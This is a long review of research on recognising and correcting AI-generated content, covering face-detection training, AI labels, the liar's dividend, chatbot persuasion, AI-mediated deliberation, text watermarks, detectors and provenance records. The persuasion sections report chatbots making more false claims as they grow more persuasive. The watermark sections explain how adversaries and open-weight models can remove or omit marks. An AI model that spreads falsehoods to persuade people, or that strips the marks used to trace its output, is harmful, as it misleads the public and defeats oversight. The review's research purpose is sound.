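Short lessons can help people spot synthetic faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that people with ordinary face recognition caught only about 31% of synthetic faces without training. A lesson of about five minutes, which pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, raised performance above chance. "Super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, caught 41% without training and benefited about as much from the lesson.

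Other attempts have had less success. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment in which three kinds of training brought people to around 60% accuracy, compared with 51% for an untrained group. The difference was too small to rule out chance. When researchers tried to improve detection, average accuracy was 65% in the review by Diel and colleagues, which also counted help from AI, and 62% in the review by Stockner and colleagues. Lessons about visible flaws also go out of date as generators stop making them.

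Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, taught people to attend to the whole face. AI-made faces tend to be more symmetrical, well proportioned and attractive than real ones, and untrained people often take these qualities as signs of a real person. All 45 participants improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled. They also became better at knowing when they were right, and an online replication succeeded. However, all the AI-made faces used in training and testing came from the StyleGAN family of generators. The team still has to find out whether the skill transfers to other generators, according to ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), an announcement from the lead researcher's university. A developer could presumably also train a generator to make less perfect faces.

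Little is known about how long the benefits of training last. Gray and colleagues tested people straight after the lesson, and Dawel's team is still working on ways to make them last. Even if a skill lasted a year, the fakes it was meant for might have disappeared by then.

Training is most valuable when it also improves people's judgement of genuine items. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), seeing a few examples raised people's accuracy from 42% to 56% on AI-made images and from 78% to 82% on real ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart rather than just call more images fake. Yet 70% of one group and 89% of another said that if they couldn't decide, they would assume the image was AI-made. The second group had judged images of more sensitive, high-stakes scenes, where wrongly rejecting real evidence would matter most.

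Warnings seem more likely to make people suspicious in general. In two experiments on deepfake videos, warnings made people more sceptical of genuine and fake videos alike, because they couldn't tell which was which. A small study in Ramos's review did find that people who knew their conversation partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't been told. But that study had only 21 participants, all women, and they could ask questions in a live conversation, which people watching a video can't do.

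Broader media literacy may also matter. *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) combined 24 experiments with 20,685 participants and found that the effects of deepfakes on credibility and sharing varied with media literacy. This doesn't show how much a media literacy course would help, since people with more media literacy may also differ in education or interest in the news.

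### What a label changes

If people can't recognise synthetic content, labels can identify it for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the labelling requirements that India and the European Union both introduced in 2026. Viewers can learn from an "AI-generated" label how an image was made, but they usually want to know whether the claim that comes with it is true.

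In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested several labels on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-made image. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, and did not detectably change people's willingness to share the post. The label "manipulated" lowered belief about twice as much and also reduced willingness to share. Because every image was misleading, the experiments could not show whether the labels would also make people doubt true claims.

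*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Participants judged 24 posts that combined true or false claims with AI-made or genuine images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI-made images, and the last group saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that didn't.

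| Post | Effect of labels in the feed |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made image | Fewer people believed it |
| True claim, AI-made image | Fewer people believed it |
| False claim, genuine image | More people believed it |
| True claim, genuine image | No clear change |

Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true. They relied on labels even when many were wrong. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

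Psychologists had already found a similar effect with fact-checking labels. When only some items carry a warning, people find the rest more credible, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

The effects in the survey were small. People correctly rejected false claims with AI-made images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. The balance of benefit and harm would differ in a real feed, because the survey used equal numbers of each kind of post. Few news organisations illustrate true stories with realistic AI images, so labels may do little harm to true claims for now. However, genuine photographs with misleading captions are common, and labelling AI images could make those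 more believable. An earlier experiment with news headlines found no such effect, so this risk needs more testing, especially with images.

Labels have even less influence on how persuasive arguments are. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw a label saying that an AI had written it, some saw a label saying that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved participants' views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Most of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far their views moved. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made text seem less accurate and made people less interested in the policy it described, but found no significant effect on their support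 for the policy.

Disclosing AI use can harm the person who discloses it more than it changes the message's influence. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people trusted others less after learning that those others had used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) adds that this happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. An employee who used AI to translate an accurate safety complaint would therefore have a reason to hide the AI use. Labelling that depends on honesty penalises honest people and may make a dishonest person's unlabelled post more credible.

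*Unspectacular Feed* describes a study in which news outlets' detailed disclosures about AI use and human oversight reduced readers' trust and willingness to subscribe, although readers had said they wanted the detail. The disclosures also led people to check sources more often. That could make the loss of trust worthwhile for correcting mistakes, because readers who check the evidence are more useful than those who simply trust the outlet, though publishers that lose subscribers may disagree.

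### Calling real evidence fake

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a former politician's real, embarrassing remarks. In most of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or called the report false. The researchers wrote these false denials, which either stressed how hard it is to know what to believe or blamed political opponents.

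Both kinds of denial reduced opposition to the politician when made in response to written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of readers opposed the politician when there was no response, compared with 32% to 34% after a denial. In a replication in November 2022, opposition fell from 58% to about 49%. Even supporters of the opposing party became less hostile.

The denials had no significant effect against video in three of four comparisons. The exception was the denial that blamed opponents, which had a significant effect in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. The researchers suggest that partisan feeling may have been stronger then, or that more people had heard of deepfakes. The comparison between text and video is imperfect because the politician had to claim that someone had fabricated the video, but only had to say that the written story was untrue.

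It is also unclear how much of the dividend comes from worries about misinformation. Claiming that a story was fake won more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to make. The denials did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the benefit, although the benefit there was already small.

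The reassuring result for video is probably the most outdated one. When Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments, few viewers had seen a convincing AI-made video of an ordinary scene, so it was natural to doubt a politician who claimed that a recording was fake. Doubts about what AI could produce also mattered in Sudan in July 2023, when the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a damaging recording was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) recounts that most commenters rejected his claim, partly because they thought AI could not yet produce the recording's inside jokes and local jargon, an argument that fewer people would find convincing today.

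Evidence against an AI company would often be written, as emails, test results or internal reports, and false denials worked best against text. The size of the effect may differ for company executives, since they don't have party supporters. But an employee who leaks a document would be wise to give journalists or regulators a way to confirm it is real before the company responds.

### What repeated exposure might change

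Most of these experiments measured people's reactions in a single session. Participants in the label survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues typically finished in 10 minutes, and those in the video study by Xue and colleagues in 13. People who see labels every day for a year might stop noticing them, or might learn that a label doesn't indicate whether a claim is true. If ordinary, harmless posts came to carry AI labels, both the stigma and the protection against false claims could fade.

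Labelling errors could also accumulate. Two-thirds of the people who had seen only correct labels in the survey said they had noticed unlabelled AI images. Most participants expected users to lose trust in labels if even rare mistakes came to light. A one-off survey can't show whether people would actually stop relying on labels, or how many mistakes it would take.

The liar's dividend could grow or shrink with repetition. Hearing many politicians dismiss true stories might slowly reduce trust in the media, even though a single denial did not. But a politician who calls every scandal fake may lose credibility. Timing matters too. Participants saw the denial almost immediately after the scandal, whereas in real life it might come days later, when people remember less of the original report, and a fact-check might come later still.

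A better test would randomly assign social media users to see different labels for several months and check at intervals how well they recognise true and false claims. This would need a platform's cooperation. It still wouldn't measure how labelling affects what people post, because it would change only what viewers see. Someone who knows that labels reduce trust may avoid AI, hide its use or pair a false claim with a genuine photograph.

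## Experiments on AI persuasion and AI-assisted deliberation

Labels barely make AI-written arguments less persuasive, so it matters whether those arguments lead people towards the truth. Most corrections require someone, such as a voter, manager or regulator, to change their mind. A chatbot could help by supplying evidence that person had missed, or it could talk them out of a correct view.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

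*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 91,000 conversations in which one of 19 AI models tried to persuade a British adult on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by about 9 points. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o.

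In the British experiments, chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the British experiments were much larger.

Bigger models were more persuasive, though ten times the computing power added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. A small open-weight model became about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o when a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. Persuasive AI is therefore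 unlikely to remain limited to the richest companies.

The team also checked the chatbots' claims, mostly with another AI model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. That model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but some changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
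|---|---|---|
| Newer training of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Picking the most promising reply (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating earlier persuasive chats (open models) | No clear change | +4.9 points |

Instructions to use facts also reduced the newer GPT-4o's accuracy, from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Accuracy presumably falls because a chatbot that needs more and more claims runs out of accurate ones.

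Rand, Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments during election campaigns. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly gave each a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her, while the pro-Trump one moved Harris supporters just over two points towards him. The shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The chatbots were told to stick to facts, but those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Participants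 knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect on unsuspecting voters could differ.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

AI changes public debate most if it can persuade people better than other people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. AI also raised about three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

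When the researchers made the AI write messages as short and slow as a person's, its advantage disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests that limiting the length of each submission and giving people time to check it could be a simple safeguard for public consultations, although the length limit would also exclude some true claims.

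This kind of safeguard is useful because listeners were poor at filtering out false claims themselves. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims the partner made. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

These effects had mostly faded at a follow-up five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A single chat is therefore unlikely to entrench a mistaken view for years. But an organisation that can afford to repeat the conversation every month has an advantage over one that can't, and an AI company can decide which positions its models can be used to argue for. An employee who objects to that company's plans could use the same technology, but would probably reach far fewer people.

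### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used similar conversations to correct false beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker found nearly all of a sample of the chatbot's claims to be true. The chatbot didn't reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened, so it was not simply making people doubt everything.

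This is the best evidence that AI can help people abandon a mistaken view. It also shows that a large amount of information can be useful, since few people have a friend who knows the details of every conspiracy theory. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The good result depended on researchers using an accurate model to argue against theories that were mostly false. In a dispute about whether a new AI system is safe, nobody may know beforehand which side is mistaken.

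### A mediator that drafts group statements

Groups make many decisions about technology, and they can be very slow. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives the example of the American formula for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and other experts discussed its faults and got a fairer formula, but this took 20 years.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator that might speed up such discussions. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people reach agreement through free discussion. It works as follows:

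1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading drafts.
4. The members rank these drafts themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
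5. The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticism. The members rank them and choose between the old winner and the new one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, but they could earn a bonus for popular statements. About two-thirds of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one.

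The discussions also changed people's views. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise when people only read one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have caused the increase.

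Protecting dissent is harder. The essay on AI mediation gives the example of the Schulze method, a common way of combining rankings. Under this method, a statement that three of five members rank first always wins, so a minority depends on the majority preferring a statement that accommodates its views. Encouragingly, the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, equal to minorities' average share of their groups, and this weight rose to 36% after the criticism. Even so, people's views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

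That is a problem when the majority is wrong. Suppose three of five engineers mistakenly think a model is safe to release. The mediator might describe both positions fairly, but it doesn't check facts, so the two who are right could end up agreeing with the other three. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement, and recommend using the mediator within a larger process. Their online citizens' assembly of 200 people heard no expert testimony. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51% after the discussions. The experiment can't show whether that was an improvement, because the question is partly about values.

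*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection to aiming for consensus. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted people to organise discussion around it. In *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) question the evidence, suggesting that participants may have trusted the mediator because they thought it was more objective than it was. Participants may not have understood the choices its designers had made, such as how to combine the rankings.

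The mediator's predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would weaken their votes in step 3. Other AI tools have represented minority positions less well than this one did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries of public discussions tended to under-represent them.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially those sceptical of AI. An AI-facilitated discussion of AI policy could therefore lose many of the people most likely to object.

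### Later experiments with groups

Later studies have tested other ways of helping groups, though they are not direct replications of the mediator study. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real money between charities. Each person proposed a split, discussed it with the others for five minutes and then proposed another. Having an AI facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one.

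The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants trusted the process more in the same conditions where the AI steered the result. They said the AI made discussions more inclusive, but the transcripts showed that participation was as unequal as before. A group's satisfaction with an AI facilitator is therefore weak evidence that the facilitator is fair.

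The results may differ from the earlier Habermas Machine results because of the task. Five minutes of live chat leaves little time for reflection, whereas the Habermas Machine gave people time to write privately and criticise a draft.

Private reflection before a group discussion seems to improve the discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, a study of 391 groups, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had some participants spend seven minutes with a chatbot before their group met. The chatbot asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, but did not argue for a side. The typical group that used the chatbot had a better discussion than about 62% of groups that watched an unrelated video. It also did better than groups whose members answered similar questions without AI. One weakness is that the same AI model asked the questions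 and scored the discussions, although the researchers compared its scores with another model's and with some human ratings.

Participants who used the chatbot did not change their opinions more overall than other participants did. They changed them earlier, while reflecting, whereas the others changed theirs during the discussion. Better arguments and more respect for opponents could still help a group hear an objection, but the experiment didn't test whether groups made better decisions.

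Junior staff find it especially hard to object. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two kinds of AI support in groups with senior and junior members. Juniors sent 15.0 messages on average without support, 13.5 when the AI offered counterarguments and 15.2 when it mediated. These differences are small compared with the variation between people. Message counts also can't measure whether the seniors took an objection seriously.

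### When models learn from the people they advise

All of these experiments treat the AI as fixed, but developers train new models partly on what people write, and people's writing increasingly reflects what models have told them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could reduce the variety of opinions and leave a population confident in a false belief, a kind of lock-in that no institution has to enforce.

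In their mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person regularly gets new evidence of their own, tells the AI what they now believe and hears its summary of everyone's beliefs. They treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence. Each time an opinion travels from the AI to its users and back, its weight is multiplied by

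(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how far each user trusts the AI. A trust of 0.1 means counting someone's confidence at a tenth of what they state.

With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.09, the result is 0.81. Old opinions fade to about 12% of their original weight after ten round trips, and new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. With both kinds of trust at 0.12, the result is 1.44, and old opinions grow to about 38 times their original weight in ten round trips. New evidence arrives too slowly to outweigh them, so early errors become permanent.

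Trust in each person usually falls as a group grows, so even millions of users may not push the formula past the threshold of 1. If the AI gives all its users together only as much weight as one fully trusted person, the formula reduces to λ₂, and lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

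Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, all played by GPT-4.1-Nano. Their starting opinions came from Reddit debates on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that summarised the group's opinions. After repeated consultations, opinions on each topic had gathered near one extreme. This shows the loop can occur in ordinary language as well as in equations. But the artificial people had instructions to consult the authority and received no new evidence, and copies of one model may be much more alike than real people.

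The real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website. The researchers measured the variety in people's messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates in the data, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

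The researchers call this early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. An update might have led people to use the chatbot for different tasks. What someone types into a chatbot is an imperfect guide to what they believe. Less variety also isn't always bad, because opinions converge when people discover the truth.

Experiments on writing give the hypothesis some indirect support. Padmakumar and He (2023) found that people who wrote essays with a model trained on human feedback produced more similar essays, while an earlier model without that training had no such effect. Using several companies' models may not solve the problem. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked many models for a metaphor about time, and most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. Similar metaphors don't prove that models make the same factual mistakes, but they are a reason to doubt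 that different chatbots give independent advice.

Models can also narrow the range of people's opinions without retraining. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that when one model edits messages for many people in a social network, a slight bias in its edits can grow as those people influence one another.

### Which experiments measure correction

A group can become more united, better informed or more polite without becoming better at reversing a bad decision. The table compares what the experiments measured.

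| Research | Change of mind | Accuracy | Reversal of a mistaken group decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | Yes | Only of the persuaders' claims | No |
| Conspiracy dialogues | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI mediator | Yes | No | No |
| Reflection before discussion | Yes | No | No |
| Charity budgets | Yes | No | No, though groups influenced real payments |
| Lock-in usage data | Only indirectly | No | No |

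The conspiracy dialogues come closest to measuring whether people correct their mistakes, but they tested only individuals who had nothing to lose by changing their minds, unlike a manager who has already spent millions on a product. The charity experiment involved real money, but there was no correct way to divide it, so it didn't test whether people corrected a mistake.

A direct test could have groups choose between two plans, then divide evidence about how the chosen plan was going among the members. Only some groups would have an AI mediator. The researchers would measure how often groups with and without a mediator abandoned a failing plan, and how long they took. They would also need to include plans that were going well, because if every plan were failing, a mediator that always encouraged second thoughts would score well.

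## Tests of watermarks, provenance records and proof of personhood

In the experiments on persuasion and deliberation, the researchers always knew which messages an AI had written. Outside those experiments, someone has to identify the AI's messages, and people who judge by eye do little better than guessing. Software can look for a watermark added by an AI company, read a provenance record attached to a file, or judge a text by its style. Proof of personhood instead checks whether a real person controls an account, regardless of what the account posts.

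### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word, but the examples here treat each token as a word). It gives every candidate word a score, then picks among the likely ones partly at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes how to hide a signal in those picks:

1. A secret key and the preceding text determine which words are favoured at this step, say a quarter of the vocabulary. The list changes from one step to the next.
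2. The model adds a small bonus to the scores of the favoured words. If "cold" and "chilly" fit equally well and only "chilly" is on the list, the model will probably write "chilly". If only one word fits, the bonus is usually too small to matter.
3. Someone with the key can later rebuild the lists, count the favoured words in a text and compare the count with what chance would produce.

The comparison uses a z-score, which *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) gives in its standard form:

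z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of favoured words found, T is the number of words in the text, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each list. If γ is 0.25, a person who doesn't know the key will use favoured words about a quarter of the time, so 200 words should contain about 50. The bottom of the fraction, about 6.1, is how far the count typically differs from 50 by chance. If the detector finds 100 favoured words, z is (100 − 50) / 6.1, or about 8.

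*A Watermark for Large Language Models* considers a detection threshold of z = 4, which should produce false alarms in about 3 of every 100,000 unmarked texts. In a 200-word text, 75 favoured words would be enough to reach this threshold. Short watermarked texts are harder to detect. If half the words in a text are favoured, z is only 2.6 after 20 words and reaches 4 after about 50.

Even at a false-alarm rate of three in 100,000, a platform that checked 10 million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 300 of them. The real number could be higher, because *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that this z-score gives more false alarms than the formula predicts.

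### SynthID-Text and its live trial

The bonus makes the model choose some words more often than it otherwise would. SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind, can avoid this by using the key to generate the randomness the model needs anyway. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which explains the version Anthropic has adopted, compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look as random to the players, but someone who knows pi can check afterwards whether the game used it.

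SynthID-Text chooses each word by a knockout tournament. Suppose a model would normally write "overcast" 60% of the time and "grey" 40% of the time. A simplified, one-round tournament draws two candidates with those probabilities. The key and the preceding words determine whether each word scores 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Over many sentences, the key favours each word equally often, so "overcast" still appears 60% of the time. But the winning words score 1 about 62% of the time, instead of 50%. After 200 such choices, the detector should find about 124 scores of 1, compared with 100 expected by chance, which gives a z-score of 3.4. More rounds can make the signal stronger.

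The signal nearly disappears when one word is much more likely than the alternatives. If two words have probabilities of 95% and 5%, the same 200 choices give an average z-score of only 0.7. Anthropic therefore expects sparser marks in code and factual passages, and says that light proofreading may leave too few to detect.

Google DeepMind tested the method on live users by watermarking some of the answers from its Gemini chatbot. The trial covered nearly 20 million responses, according to Nature Asia, and found no statistically significant difference between the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of marked and unmarked answers. Raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. This is good evidence that a company can watermark text without annoying its customers, which removes one reason not to do it. The ratings don't measure how well the watermarks survive deliberate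 attempts to remove them.

### What a watermark can establish

A sufficiently determined adversary can remove any watermark. Any passage has a vast number of equally good alternatives, and only a small fraction of them match the watermark's key closely enough for a detector to flag them. With enough effort, someone can therefore find an unmarked version that is just as useful. Zhang and colleagues proved a general form of this result in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), under fairly mild assumptions about what the adversary can do. Designers can still make removal harder, which is useful because many people who post AI text probably make no effort to hide it.

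Open-weight models weaken the scheme further. When a company runs a model as a service, it controls the step that chooses each word and can add the watermark there. People who download a model run that step themselves and can leave the watermark out. Researchers have trained watermarks into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove the watermark with more training. Rules that require AI output to be marked therefore mostly affect the customers of companies that follow the law. A campaign that wants to fake thousands of complaints can use an open-weight model instead, and even small ones can be persuasive.

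A watermark can mislead people even when it works perfectly. Anthropic says that a mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a translated text carries the mark even if a person wrote the original. If an engineer used Claude to translate a truthful report about a dangerous product, the manufacturer could cite the detector's result as seemingly scientific proof that the report is AI-generated. This would be an example of the liar's dividend, in which people benefit from dismissing true evidence as fake.

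Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company marks its text at all. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the text detector is in private preview, open to selected businesses and to eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried to detect the mark without the key (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026). He used a published test in which a model repeatedly copies a controlled string of digits and then chooses one of four words. A watermark should bias the choice in a way that depends on the digits.

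The test found nothing in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Experiments on an open model suggested a possible reason. SynthID-Text doesn't mark a word if the text just before it has appeared earlier, so if a company counts the user's prompt as earlier text, the words the test examines are unmarked. A redesigned test found a tilt in Fable and none in two other Claude models that were unmarked at the time. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others. This broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance, so he counted the result as inconclusive. An open model with no watermark also showed a tilt of about the same size. Anthropic later listed the two other Claude models as marked, and one of them then showed the same tilt as Fable, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation.

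A regulator who wants to verify that a company watermarks its text will most likely need the key, or at least supervised use of the detector, because testing without them takes a lot of work and gives only a probable answer.

### Detectors that work without a key

Companies such as GPTZero and Pangram sell detectors that judge a text by its style. These detectors don't need anyone's cooperation and can flag text from open-weight models, but on long texts they make more mistakes than checking for a strong watermark does. A larger share of their flags are wrong when synthetic content is rare, as is also true of people's own suspicions.

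Suppose a detector catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 100 of 1,000 items are synthetic, it flags 90 of them along with 45 of the 900 genuine items, so a third of its flags are wrong.

| Synthetic share | Correct flags per 1,000 items | False alarms per 1,000 items | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 85% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
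| 40% | 360 | 30 | 8% |

The same detector is nearly useless for accusing individuals in the first row and fairly good in the last. In every row, a government office that deleted all flagged complaints would lose 5% of the genuine ones, and some groups might lose more than others. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on essays by non-native speakers of English and found that they wrongly flagged 61% on average. Detectors have changed since then, but an office that uses one should still check whose complaints it flags.

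### How many posts AI writes

*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) presents GPTZero's measurements of AI writing on social media, based on posts that users of its browser extension scanned as they scrolled. Between July and October 2026, GPTZero's detector flagged 18% of posts on five platforms as AI-written. The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X, and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. The detector flagged longer posts more often, including 38% of those between 1,000 and 2,000 characters. LinkedIn's share had been about 30% in March, according to Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026).

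False alarms distort these figures, but one can correct for them if the error rates are known:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Correcting for the invented error rates in the table would raise LinkedIn's 42% to about 44% and lower X's 13% to 9%. The 5% on Reddit and YouTube would fall to zero, since false alarms alone could produce it. So the contrast between LinkedIn and Reddit is much more believable than the exact figure for Reddit.

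Other companies have also found a lot of AI writing on LinkedIn, but their estimates differ. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports that Pangram's detector flagged one in four long posts across social media. That study covered about a million posts, and two-thirds of the flagged ones came from LinkedIn, according to *LinkedIn found in the deep end of the AI slop pool* (Pash, 2026). *More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (AdNews, 2026) reports a far higher figure from a third company, Originality.ai, which classified 81% of 5,000 LinkedIn posts from July as likely AI, compared with roughly half in late 2024.

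Part of the gap between 42% and 81% comes from differences in the samples. Originality.ai looked only at public posts of at least 100 words on nine topics, while GPTZero's figure covers the posts its users scrolled past. People who install an AI detector may also see unusual feeds. All three companies sell detection and benefit from alarming numbers, so a study by a group that doesn't sell it would be useful.

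For correctability, the share of AI-written posts also matters less than whether the posts express real people's views. A nurse who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about hospital software is still objecting, but none of these detectors can distinguish that complaint from a thousand attributed to invented nurses.

### How provenance records get lost

Provenance records state how a file was made, so people don't have to guess from its style. Most use an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Under this standard, a camera or AI tool that creates a picture writes a short statement of which tool made the file and when. It then computes a fingerprint of the picture, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single pixel, and signs both with its maker's secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching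 public key, then compute the fingerprint again to see whether the picture has changed. An editing program can add its own signed record that refers to the earlier one, so the file builds up a history.

A valid provenance record shows who signed it and that nobody has altered the file since. It doesn't show whether the signer told the truth or whether the photographer staged the scene. Still, it can help people defend genuine evidence, which labels on AI images can't do. For example, if a journalist receives a photograph of an accident with an intact record from the camera, that record is good evidence against a claim that the photograph is a deepfake.

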